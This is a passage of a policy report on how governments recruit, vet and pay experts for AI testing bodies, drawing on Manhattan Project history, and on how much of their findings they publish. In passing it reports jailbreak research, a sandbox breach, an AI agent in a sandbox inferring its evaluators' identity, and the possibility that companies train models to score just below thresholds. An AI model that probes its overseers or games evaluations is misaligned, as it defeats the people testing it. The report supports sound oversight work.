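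Irving also had room to change what he did. At first he spent about four-fifths of his advisory time on safety cases. By the end he spent about that share across most of the institute's research teams and the rest on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The AI Security Institute also offers recruits freedom to pursue research without product pressure, early access to several companies' models, opportunities to publish, and five days a year plus a stipend for learning. The early access gives the government an advantage over richer rivals, few of which would let a researcher study a competitor's unreleased model.

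A period in government can also help a career. Irving is leaving to start a non-profit research organisation near San Francisco, and will continue to advise the institute. Fixed terms make the lost pay easier to calculate. UK AISI has appointed many of its senior recruits for 24 months, and NIST offers posts that it can extend to four years. Someone on $500,000 who spent two years at the General Schedule ceiling would give up about $600,000 before tax. A person with savings from a company job may be able to afford that, but younger researchers with debts and anyone supporting a family in an expensive city can't.

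Irving's account leaves out people who refused an offer or never applied, so it can't show how many good people the pay puts off. UK AISI could learn much more by recording why candidates turn down offers and why staff leave, and it could publish the totals.

American evidence on motives is mixed. The America First Policy Institute argues that many leading AI researchers choose an employer for its mission and start-up atmosphere, and see federal service as slow and lacking in prestige. It cites a finding that only 47 per cent of government workers think their workplace meaningfully recognises differences in performance. But the US Tech Force received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, for 1,000 places. This suggests that many technologists will consider government pay, but it is weak evidence about experts in frontier AI, because filling in a form takes little effort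 and the programme mostly wanted people early in their careers.

The think tank also points out that recruits may have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. For someone whose wealth is mainly in a fast-growing AI company, this could cost more than taking a lower salary, and no realistic pay rise would make up for it.

### Should AI experts have their own pay scale?

Governments already make exceptions for other scarce experts. In the United States, several financial regulators, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, set pay outside the General Schedule because they compete with banks and law firms for staff. The Pentagon can hire a limited number of "highly qualified experts" outside the normal hiring rules and pay them more than colleagues in comparable posts. The America First Policy Institute proposes extending that power to other agencies and letting each hire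 up to 20 AI experts. Doubling a $195,200 salary for 20 people would add about $3.9 million a year in pay.

The argument for paying more is strongest for the few people who lead teams. A good research director attracts other researchers, decides which tests are worth building and can tell a minister when a company's evidence is poor. If the government loses such a person over a $100,000 difference in pay, it may lose some of the team too, and hiring a replacement could take months.

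Other civil servants can reasonably complain about this gap in pay, however. An official with the same £74,605 base as a top researcher at UK AISI, but no technical allowance, earns about half as much. That official may run the institute's security or negotiate its access to models, and the researchers can't work without either. Managers at Los Alamos spent a good deal of their time dealing with smaller pay gaps than this.

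The British allowance addresses part of the complaint because it pays for a particular skill and leaves the base salary unchanged. If experience in testing models becomes common, the institute can offer new recruits a smaller allowance without changing the rest of the pay system. UK AISI also publishes the bands, so staff can see that managers aren't making private deals. A separate scale for an entire agency is simpler to run, but it is harder to reverse and raises the pay of people whose skills are not scarce.

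Critics of special pay also warn that the government would lose a bidding war, and a company can indeed beat any public salary if it badly wants someone. Higher government pay could also draw people away from universities and non-profit evaluators, which would leave the country with no more independent experts than before. But a testing body needs only a hundred or so people who already find the work attractive, and it can get them without matching company pay if the pay cut is small enough for them to accept. Raising a senior scientist's salary from $197,200 to $285,000 could persuade a researcher with children to stay for another two years, even though it would not impress somebody with a multimillion-dollar offer.

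UK AISI's experience suggests that salaries around £145,000 are enough to build a strong team, at least in London and for now. Total pay did not rise between the two adverts, so the institute should watch whether candidates begin to refuse offers. The American centre's more basic problem is a shortage of money. None of its technical teams was hiring at the end of September, so a higher salary scale would not have brought in anyone. If the centre doubled the pay of its most senior fifth on its present appropriation, it could afford two to four fewer people out of about 22. Congress would do more good by first funding extra posts, while the centre used bonuses and senior scientific salaries, which the law already allows, for the few leaders it can't do without.

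## How can outside experts get security clearance quickly?

An expert who has accepted a government job may still have to wait for a security clearance. In September 2026 the American cyber defence agency had about 250 prospective hires waiting for one, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (2026). The Manhattan Project avoided much of this delay by letting people start after routine checks, and its commander could overrule his security officers, but the project also employed several people who spied for the Soviet Union.

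### What a clearance involves

An American applicant fills in a form about citizenship, past homes, education, jobs, family, associates, and foreign connections and travel, according to ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Frequently Asked Questions*. Investigators check the answers and may interview the applicant's relatives, friends, neighbours, employers and colleagues. An adjudicator then reads the file and decides whether to trust the person.

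The two US clearance levels that matter most for AI experts are Secret and Top Secret. Some intelligence is also "sensitive compartmented information", which requires a further review and approval. Clearance holders may see only the information at their level that they need for their job.

Britain has more levels of vetting. All recruits to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) must pass a criminal record check and the baseline personnel security standard, and the institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for the next level, a counter-terrorist check. Some posts require higher clearance. AISI's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, a July 2026 job advert, makes the appointment conditional on Security Check (SC) clearance, which the institute sponsors. Developed vetting, which is higher than SC, is for people who regularly see top-secret material.

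Much AI oversight involves no state secrets. Staff who attack a chatbot's filters, build a cyber range or review a safety case may see a company's confidential information, but a confidentiality agreement can cover that. They need a clearance when they compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons, or when they use intelligence about a foreign model. Work on an incident can also start to require a clearance, for example if investigators begin to suspect that a foreign state caused it. Because nobody can predict what a crisis will involve, the Institute for Law & AI thinks it prudent to clear crisis experts even if they may never need classified information.

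### How the wartime programmes vetted people

The NDRC expected to work mainly for the Army and Navy, so it adopted matching security rules, including a clearance for every employee. OSRD kept this system and added controls as it placed more contracts, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. This modest system was enough until the spring of 1942, when the uranium programme began to grow into an industry with tens of thousands of workers.

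The Army then took over the programme and its security. Major John Lansdale, a lawyer before the war, ran a small counter-intelligence group that reported to General Leslie Groves, the project's commander. The project later acquired its own detachment of counter-intelligence agents and eleven branch offices across the country.

Employees first went through routine clearance. The investigators later looked more deeply into people whose early results suggested a risk, or about whom the routine checks had found too little. Scientists who had recently arrived from abroad, especially from Axis-controlled countries, were typical cases. Groves later recalled that "speed of accomplishment was paramount," and the project was always short of trained people, so its leaders weighed the risk a doubtful employee posed against what he or she could contribute.

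The rest of the federal government often did much less. The Civil Service Commission was supposed to check applicants' loyalty, but it built up a backlog and applied its new standard to only a limited number of them. Agencies instead relied almost exclusively on an oath and a signed affidavit from each recruit (Wulf, *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission*, 1976).

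In 1941 Congress also gave the FBI $100,000 to investigate federal employees for subversion. Officials reviewed several thousand complaints and dismissed 36 people, a result that a government committee called "utterly disproportionate to the resources expended." Wulf suggests that officials did not regard most Communist-front organisations as subversive and that agencies were badly prepared to judge such cases, so the low number doesn't prove that the workforce was loyal.

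### Groves and Oppenheimer

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had worked on the bomb since late 1941, but he had only an interim clearance from OSRD when Groves chose him in February 1943 to run the Los Alamos laboratory. Oppenheimer had given money to Communist-supported causes, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law were former Communists, although the National Counterintelligence Center states that he never joined the party. Vannevar Bush and the other scientific leaders generally knew about his past.

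That spring Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, an Army counter-intelligence officer, was investigating suspected Soviet espionage at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, and he came to suspect Oppenheimer too. On 29 June he reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party. Pash gave Groves three options:

- replace Oppenheimer as soon as possible
- train a deputy who could take over from him
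- call him to Washington, warn him that the government knew of his Communist ties, and keep the project under tight control

Pash recommended the third. He expected Oppenheimer to cooperate to protect his reputation and the honour that success would bring. He also proposed giving Oppenheimer two bodyguards, supposedly to protect him from Axis agents. The bodyguards would be trained counter-intelligence men and would also watch him.

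Groves directed on 15 July that Oppenheimer be cleared. A few days later, he ordered his staff to issue the clearance without delay, regardless of what information they had about him. "He is absolutely essential to the project," Groves wrote.

Four years later Groves, who had been responsible for both security and building the bomb on time, told the secretary of war that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared Oppenheimer. Most vetting offices would probably refuse in similar cases, because an official who will be blamed for a spy but not for a late project has good reason to say no.

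The decision soon looked riskier. In late August Oppenheimer told Pash that a close friend had acted as a go-between for Soviet officials and staff at Berkeley, but he would not name the friend until Groves ordered him to. The National Counterintelligence Center considers it unlikely that the friend, literature professor Haakon Chevalier, passed on any secrets. Oppenheimer's laboratory produced the bomb within two years, though the government withdrew his clearance in 1954.

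### The cost of trusting too much, and too little

The project's vetting failed several times. Employees of the Radiation Laboratory passed information to local Communists, who gave it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into harmless posts where it could watch them. A Soviet agent also obtained a good deal of technical information from staff at the project's Chicago laboratory.

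The Soviet Union got its most useful secrets from Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and German refugee, went there with the British team and passed the Soviets much of what he learned about the bomb. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, helped others steal secrets from the laboratory. The project's agents learned of the spying there only after the war, and the British did not arrest Fuchs until 1950.

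These failures happened despite serious effort. One agent worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years to watch suspects, according to *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, also from FAS, reports that the project opened more than 1,500 leak investigations. Most of the leaks came from carelessness or ignorance, which a background check does little to prevent.

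Excluding people also does harm, though the harm is harder to see. In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium. The British authorities had kept them out of radar research because of their foreign origins, so that work lost two outstanding physicists. They were free to work on uranium largely because few officials yet thought it important. If the government had barred them from uranium research too, the calculation might have come much later.

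A ban on refugees would have kept out Fuchs, but also Frisch and Peierls, and it would not have kept out Greenglass. Refugees were also among the first to take atomic secrecy seriously. In 1939, refugee physicists in the United States proposed that scientists stop publishing on uranium fission, and their American colleagues at first rejected the idea.

### How long a clearance takes in 2026

According to the Institute for Law & AI, a Secret clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with compartmented access usually takes six months to more than a year. Official figures for 2026 vary widely because they cover different groups of people and different parts of the process.

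| Measure | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary decision that lets a person start work, April–June 2026 | 11 days | 24 days |
| Whole process across government, fastest 90% of cases, January–March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
| Whole process for contractors' staff, fastest 90% of cases, October–December 2025 | 156 days | 227 days |
| Average over all cases, reported in September 2026 | At least 176 days | 243 days |
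| Government's target for the whole process | 40 days | 75 days |

The preliminary, government-wide and target figures come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, a group of senior officials in charge of vetting reform, sorts jobs by risk, so its figures for moderate-risk and high-risk posts cover Secret and Top Secret clearances and some other checks. The contractor figures come from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026).

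The averages that ClearanceJobs reported in September cover all cases, including the slowest tenth that older statistics left out, so they can't show whether waits have grown since the winter. The Secret figure in the table combines the investigation and adjudication times but excludes time for the initial paperwork.

Official announcements can make the process sound much faster than it is. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) reported an average of 57 days for Top Secret cases, but this covered only the investigation, and only the fastest 90 per cent of cases. Some of the statistics may also be wrong. *DCSA Processing Times*, a job board's guide for hiring managers, notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found errors in 36 of the 42 official timeliness statistics it sampled.

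Even so, the process seems to have become faster. For the fastest 90 per cent of high-risk cases, it took 220 days in the summer of 2025 and 148 days by early 2026. This reversed the trend GAO found between the 2022 and 2025 fiscal years, when initial Top Secret clearances took longer and longer. The improvement may not last, because the number of pending investigations is rising again.

For Top Secret cases, investigators take 97 days on average and adjudicators take 126 to reach a decision. The gap is wider for Secret cases, with 59 days for the investigation and 117 for the decision. The Institute for Law & AI recommends paying for more investigators, but on these figures, hiring only investigators would not shorten the decision stage, which takes longer.

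Software may help with adjudication. An automated service already decides simpler cases and gets people to work weeks sooner. The council wants 68 agencies to use it, and 39 of them have adopted it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which conducts most American background investigations, is also using AI to make very small decisions and pass the results to a human. The agency says this cuts checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, 2026), but the averages reported three months later show that few applicants were getting a complete clearance nearly that fast.

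### Who can't get one

Only American citizens can hold a full American security clearance, although the government can give foreigners limited access to particular information. Immigrants make up a large share of the top AI researchers in the United States, so the rule excludes many people CAISI might want for its most sensitive work.

In Britain, the main obstacle to clearance is the residence requirement. UK AISI encourages people of any nationality to apply, but a candidate for SC clearance should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. A foreign researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind in London for six years could meet this condition, while a British citizen returning from four years at a San Francisco lab might not. The word "normally" leaves room for exceptions, which the institute will need if it wants to recruit from American companies.

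Past drug use is another barrier in the United States. Agencies often reject applicants who have used an illegal drug in the previous year, including marijuana in states where it is legal. Some agencies tolerate almost no past use, while others overlook anything that happened several years ago. The national guidelines set no fixed period, and adjudicators are meant to consider the whole person. Experts told the Institute for Law & AI that the rules especially put off people in Silicon Valley, and some of these people probably never apply. If all agencies followed one published rule, potential applicants would at least know in advance whether they had a chance.

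### Letting people start before the investigation ends

An interim clearance lets someone start work while the full investigation continues, once officials have checked the forms and found no obvious problem. Experts told the Institute for Law & AI that this can save several months. One said the Pentagon had recently begun issuing interim clearances in days or weeks. Other agencies restrict people with interim clearances so heavily that these people can do little useful work.

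The government already lets about 80 per cent of the people it vets start in some form before a final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), although only about half of agencies supplied data for this estimate. Officials first check the form, the fingerprints and the records most likely to reveal a problem. Permission to start work does not necessarily include access to classified material, so a testing body should agree in advance with its security office on what interim staff may see.

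A document released by the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, gives some evidence about the risk of interim clearance. Of 554 applicants who received it, the agency later dismissed five, or about 1 per cent, because of their full investigations. The 554 were a screened group, since the agency had already turned away other applicants after a records check and a lie-detector interview. A full investigation can also miss a careful spy, as Fuchs's case shows, so the true number of bad risks could be higher than five. But that is also a reason to doubt the full investigation, so it gives little support for making everyone wait for one.

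The wartime record supports this remedy well. The Manhattan Project checked most people quickly and saved deeper investigations for doubtful cases, which is a sensible way to use a small number of investigators. It also kept checking people after they had started work. The modern equivalent is continuous vetting, in which automated searches of official records alert security staff to new problems.

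### Clearing people in advance

A government can also complete the investigation before it needs the expert, as the proposed reserve corps would. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency more than $5,000, according to the Institute for Law & AI, so clearing 200 reservists would cost a little over $1 million, plus the cost of staff to manage them. That is worth spending to avoid a five-month wait for help during a cyberattack.

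An early precedent is the roster the NSA kept of outside mathematicians and engineers who served on its advisory panels or were candidates for them. The roster had a column for each person's clearance status and included the mathematicians David Blackwell and Andrew Gleason and the computer engineer Jay Forrester. It shows that a secret agency could keep track of eminent outsiders, but not how quickly the agency could put them to work in an emergency.

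Reserve clearances also have to be maintained. A contractor's employee who has had no active access to classified information for more than two years needs a new clearance, and AI researchers often change employers. If the reserve were only a list of names, its members would gradually lose their clearances, so the government would have to give them some classified work or training every year.

### Accepting another agency's clearance

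American agencies are supposed to accept one another's clearances, but an expert who moves between agencies can wait weeks or months, even if the new job requires the same or a lower level of clearance. Agencies interpret the standards differently, especially on drug use, and follow different review procedures.

The delay in transferring an existing clearance is avoidable. When someone with a clearance moves within the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), the transfer takes at most about two days. The government's vetting agency has been merging clearance records into one database, which should make transfers between departments easier. Easier transfers would help CAISI borrow a weapons chemist from the Department of Energy, for example, but would do little for a researcher from an AI company who has never held a clearance.

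Accepting another government's clearances can be risky. Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, reached Los Alamos through an exchange with Britain, so the Americans relied partly on Britain's decision to choose him. Agencies in the same country can reduce this risk by sharing the investigation file as well as the decision, so the new employer can see what the investigators found.

### Splitting the work

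Some experts may not need a clearance if managers separate the secret part of a job from the rest. The Manhattan Project did this on a huge scale by organising employees into small teams that knew only their own part of the work. Most employees did not know what their factory was making. Many scientists complained that such restrictions slowed them down.

An AI testing body can divide the work more simply. Engineers without clearances can build the sandbox, write the scaffolding and use harmless chemistry questions to check that the software works. A few cleared chemists can then add the real questions on a separate secure system and mark the answers. The same division would let a foreign researcher work on most cyber evaluations while a cleared colleague handled intelligence about a specific hostile group.

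Splitting the work into open and secret parts works less well when the problem itself is unclear. If a model behaves oddly only in the secret version of a test, the engineer who understands the scaffolding may be unable to see the transcript that would explain why. Somebody has to be cleared to work on both parts, so splitting the work reduces the number of clearances a team needs but doesn't eliminate them. Frisch and Peierls made their discovery on a subject that nobody had yet closed to them, which is a good argument for keeping the open part large.

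### Letting a senior official accept the risk

American agencies can sometimes waive a problem such as recent drug use when they badly need a particular person. The Institute for Law & AI found that they grant these waivers case by case, without consistent standards even within a single agency. It suggests that agency heads use waivers more systematically and explain in writing why the person's skills are essential.

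Groves's order to clear Oppenheimer is the best-known precedent, and some of its details are worth copying. Groves knew about Oppenheimer's past and had Pash's report before he decided, so he overruled an investigation rather than skipping it. He issued the order in his own name. His agents kept watching Oppenheimer, and a bodyguard was with him almost continuously.

One famous success is not enough to show that accepting doubtful people usually works, and nobody has published a count of the others the project accepted. A minister could also abuse the power to accept them by bringing in a friend. A government should therefore give that power to the official who runs the testing programme and will answer for both a leak and a missed danger, and require that official to record each decision for an outside inspector. The power should be used rarely, because most AI experts have nothing alarming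 in their past and are only waiting for somebody to read their file. For them, an interim clearance is faster and safer.

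## How much of the work should be secret?

Staff who test frontier AI learn things that could help an attacker, embarrass a company or displease a minister. In June 2026 US officials told the American testing centre to stop publishing its evaluations of leading models, while the British institute continued to describe serious faults in named models. Both governments keep some findings secret, and it would be irresponsible not to.

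### Three kinds of secret

A dangerous finding is information that somebody could use to cause harm, such as a method that reliably gets weapons instructions out of a chatbot. That method may stop being dangerous when the company fixes the weakness, but a working recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous for decades. Test questions need protection too, because models learn published ones.

Company information includes a model's design, its release date and how its filters work. A company that shares these details with testers wants to keep them from its competitors, and most of the details lose their commercial value once a newer model comes out. A company may also want to hide that its model behaved badly, but embarrassment is a much weaker reason for secrecy.

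Officials speak more frankly when they don't expect their words to become public. That is a good reason to keep drafts, advice to ministers and arguments between agencies secret, but not the resulting decisions or the rules companies are supposed to follow.

| Kind of secret | Example | What ends the need for secrecy | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous finding | A working way round a model's filters | A fix, if one is possible | Withhold the method, but report the weakness once the company has had time to fix it |
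| Company information | The design of an unreleased model | The model's release or replacement | Agree in writing what is confidential and for how long |
| Government deliberation | Advice on whether to restrict a model | Usually the decision itself | Protect the advice, but publish the decision and the rules behind it |

A single report can contain all of these. An official who classifies the whole report because of one paragraph also hides everything the public could safely read, so testers should keep the sensitive parts in a separate document from the start.

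### Secrecy inside the wartime projects

The wartime programmes also kept secrets from their own staff through compartmentalisation, which limits each person to the secrets needed for their own task. OSRD's limits on what its divisions could tell one another suited its structure, since Gross and Sampat describe the divisions as relatively independent. By December 1942 the NDRC, then OSRD's weapons branch, had 18 core divisions, two panels and two special sections. But OSRD also had to bring people together. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of OSRD's leaders, wrote that the basic problem was to connect the laboratory, pilot plant and factory with one another and with the battlefront.

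General Leslie Groves applied the rule much more strictly in the Manhattan Project. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), he treated compartmentalisation as the core of the project's security. He also thought it kept scientists working on the bomb instead of following their curiosity elsewhere. The physicist Leo Szilard, who worked at the project's Chicago laboratory, held that compartmentalisation slowed the work, because scientists who each had part of an answer could not put the parts together. Neither man was neutral, since Groves had enforced the rule and Szilard quarrelled with him for much of the war. Any estimate of the delay is a guess, because nobody can rerun the project without the rule.

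J. Robert Oppenheimer made an important exception at Los Alamos by holding a regular colloquium where scientists from the whole laboratory discussed one another's problems. Groves disliked it but let it continue. The laboratory stood on an isolated mesa and censors read its mail, so in effect the project restricted the scientists' contact with outsiders more than their discussions with one another. These open discussions probably also helped the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs, who could learn about more of the bomb than his own calculations required.

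The physicist Richard Feynman told a famous story about the harm compartmentalisation can do. His 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below* describes a group that used IBM punched-card machines to do calculations for the bomb. The Army had chosen bright young men with engineering ability but hadn't told them what the numbers were for, and they finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission from the security staff for Feynman to tell them. By Feynman's account, the men began to invent better methods and to work at night without supervision, and they finished nine problems in the next three months.

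That is nine times the earlier rate, but the explanation may not account for all of it. Feynman had also just taken over the group, its members had gained months of practice, and they had learned to run several problems through the machines at once. He was recalling his own team's success thirty years later, so he may have embellished the story. The anecdote makes it plausible that people work better when they know what their work is for, but it can't show how much speed a project gains from openness. In this case, telling them revealed little secret information, because they did not need to learn how to design a bomb.

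An AI testing body can make the same distinction. An engineer who builds the software for a biological weapons test should know what danger the test is meant to detect, even if she never sees the questions. Strict compartments would do the most harm after an incident like UK AISI's in July 2026, because security staff and researchers then have to work from the same evidence.

### What the British institute publishes

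The UK's AI Security Institute publishes a lot for a body that works with national security agencies. In November 2025 it described how three of Anthropic's models, including a pre-release version of one, had behaved in its alignment tests. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It also gives away much of its software, including Inspect, the platform it uses to run its tests. Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* reports that other governments and some leading AI developers were already using Inspect by November 2024.

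The institute has also been open about its own failures. It publicly disclosed the July incident on 4 August, a week after its staff noticed the breach. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the institute changed its evaluation protocols as a result. In October the institute described its security improvements and the work still to do. An earlier post, from April, described how an AI agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name, inferred a human operator's identity and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite precautions against this.

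But the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The New York Times. The newspaper agreed to withhold the name of the chatbot that gave the red team instructions for making anthrax. Ilott and Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote that it could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material. They also said that its tests were not government safety certificates and that it never endorsed a model. Refusing to endorse models is a sensible rule for any body that publishes, since a company could otherwise quote a mild result in its advertising.

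The AI Security Institute has announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft and voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, but its list of announcements does not give the terms. The best guide to what these agreements allow is the institute's practice. It has published damaging findings about models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its arrangements with them evidently permit this at least some of the time. It is less clear whether a company can ask for changes or a delay, and outsiders can't tell how many reports went unpublished. The institute could answer these questions by publishing a standard agreement with the commercial details removed.

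### How the American centre stopped reporting on leading models

In early May 2026 the American centre, then called CAISI, was expanding its tests of companies' models. Its director at the time, Chris Fall, said the new collaborations would help it "scale our work in the public interest," according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). That month the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the department gave no explanation.

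On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking skills of AI models. The director of the NSA would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". The Treasury, the NSA and the cyber defence agency led the work. CAISI's parent, NIST, had only a consulting role.

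The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order promised to protect these developers' intellectual property and allowed nondisclosure requirements. The agencies could share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order did not mention sharing them with the public.

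A week later, on 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the instruction as a pause while the government implemented the executive order. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, describes it as a direction to stop and mentions no end date. Both accounts rely on the Journal's unnamed sources. The order mentions neither CAISI nor a halt to publication, so officials could have implemented it without stopping the reports.

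The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre in November, so we have to infer the reasons for the halt. Criminals could use a ranking of models by hacking skill to choose one. If companies knew the exact threshold for a covered model, they could train a model to score just below it. Detailed results could also show foreign governments how far American companies had got and which models were worth stealing.

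Classification also carries security risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could create a target for attackers. It also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking skills. If officials base more decisions like that on classified scores, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the scores justified them.

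Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the halt in a letter on 26 June to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd accepted much of the security case (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and named real dangers, including foreign adversaries stealing technology and states trying to corrupt a model's training data. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's public reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked the two officials to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible".

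Budd's request left officials free to withhold anything they considered dangerous, so it is hard to dismiss as naive. He also wrote that the order let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments. Under the order's text, the director decides which models are covered, but the agencies are jointly responsible for sharing assessments. The Commerce Department could therefore argue for more openness without asking the president to change the order.

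### The position at the end of 2026

The centre still publishes some of its research, although the Associated Press report published by ABC News in November says it has stopped. NIST's list of the centre's work includes assessments, published after the halt, of the Chinese models GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. It also includes advice on preparing for incidents and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. But it has no new report devoted to an American model.

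The halt may have changed less than the headlines implied. On the same list, the last evaluation focused on American models appears to be a joint test with the British institute in 2024, well before the halt. The instruction may have blocked reports that CAISI was about to publish, or it may have formalized an existing practice.

The government has been just as secretive about the new testing framework. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 7 August that many details of the process remained confidential. The White House finalised the framework that month but had not released it by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

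The non-profit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for information about the Trump administration's AI testing framework. Hale (2026) reports the allegation that secrecy could hide corruption and the manipulation of AI models (*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

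The allegation remains unproven, and the secrecy makes it hard to test. Officials can reasonably keep their drafts and the classified benchmark secret, but they have a weak case for withholding the finished framework, which sets out what the government asks of companies and offers in return. Participating companies need to know the terms, and so does anyone checking that the government treats all companies alike.

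### What secrecy buys and what it costs

Companies share more when they trust testers to keep quiet, as OSRD found in its malaria programme. The agreements that gave NIST access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service.

UK AISI's experience suggests that companies will accept more publicity than this. The institute tested OpenAI's next model even after publishing a critical report on GPT-6 Astra in September, and its researchers kept access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 while they investigated the July incident. Other companies may be more sensitive, though, and even these two might have shared more under stricter secrecy.

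Secrecy hinders attackers most when it covers methods. A general statement about what a model can do helps them less, because anyone can experiment with a public model. CAISI's own reports make a wider ban hard to defend. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (17 July 2026) reported that this freely downloadable model would help develop cyberattacks and that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can also get round its safeguards. If the government can safely publish those findings, it could publish an equally general sentence about an American model that the public already uses.

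The security argument for secrecy is stronger for unreleased models, since outsiders cannot yet find out for themselves what these models can do, and a report might encourage theft. But secrecy also gives defenders, such as banks, less time to fix their systems. UK AISI published its results on Mythos while Anthropic was still withholding the model from the public, and security experts cited them widely.

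Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch, as when the uranium committee neglected the British calculations, which sat in its chairman's safe. Outsiders may notice a fault in an AI test if they can read how it worked, but they have nothing to check if the government says only that it tested the model.

Publication probably helps with recruitment as well. Researchers who expect to return to a university or a company need work they can show employers. The American centre can still let them publish on methods and on Chinese models, but not on its most interesting subject. The Associated Press mentions departures from the centre without linking them to the halt, and nobody has measured how many candidates the halt has put off.

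Citizens need some evidence that the checks happen. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the results with the public. Unlike a crash report, a report on an AI model's faults could help someone attack people. But an AI testing body can at least say which models it tested, which dangers it looked for and how many serious faults it found. A government that publishes none of this asks citizens to trust a body whose failures nobody outside would notice. An American body that publishes reports only on foreign models makes the problem worse, because readers may suspect it of promoting American products.

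### Delays, annexes and cleared reviewers

Delayed publication works well for weaknesses that a company can fix. The testers report the problem privately, the company gets a fixed period to repair it, and the testers then publish. The period should end automatically unless a named official extends it and gives a reason, since a delay without an end date easily becomes permanent. This approach does little for knowledge that stays dangerous, such as a laboratory procedure for making a toxin. It also doesn't suit downloadable models, because copies of the old version remain in use after the developer releases a safer one.

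Old results are also useful for measuring trends. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute cited internal tests from 2025 in a study of how far downloadable models trail the best closed ones in hacking skill. The gap was 4 to 7 months for the recent models it tested, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The earlier results had probably lost most of their value to attackers by then, but readers needed them to see that the gap had narrowed.

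A public summary with a classified annex is faster. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much a summary can safely contain. It came out on 23 July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. On average, the model completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best models achieved for an average of 20 flaws.

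The two institutes also explained that their simulated network had no active defenders and that they had switched off the American models' safeguards. The browser test is public, so other researchers can repeat it. The main weakness is that the text gives the leading American models' results only as a group. A hospital choosing between two of them can't tell which is more dangerous, and no company faces pressure to improve. A better summary would name each model and keep the attack transcripts in the annex. It should also include a note that the annex exists, so readers know the summary is incomplete.

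Somebody independent then has to read the annex. A government could give security clearances to a few outside reviewers, such as university researchers with no money in AI companies, and let them inspect the tests, the transcripts and the cuts made for publication. The executive order already allows agencies to share assessments with researchers, so the American government could try this without a new order.

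The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund independent evaluators. That body could also supply the reviewers. The paper argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by companies or by vendors they select. This overlooks UK AISI's tests, but the US government has published little testing of its own on American models.

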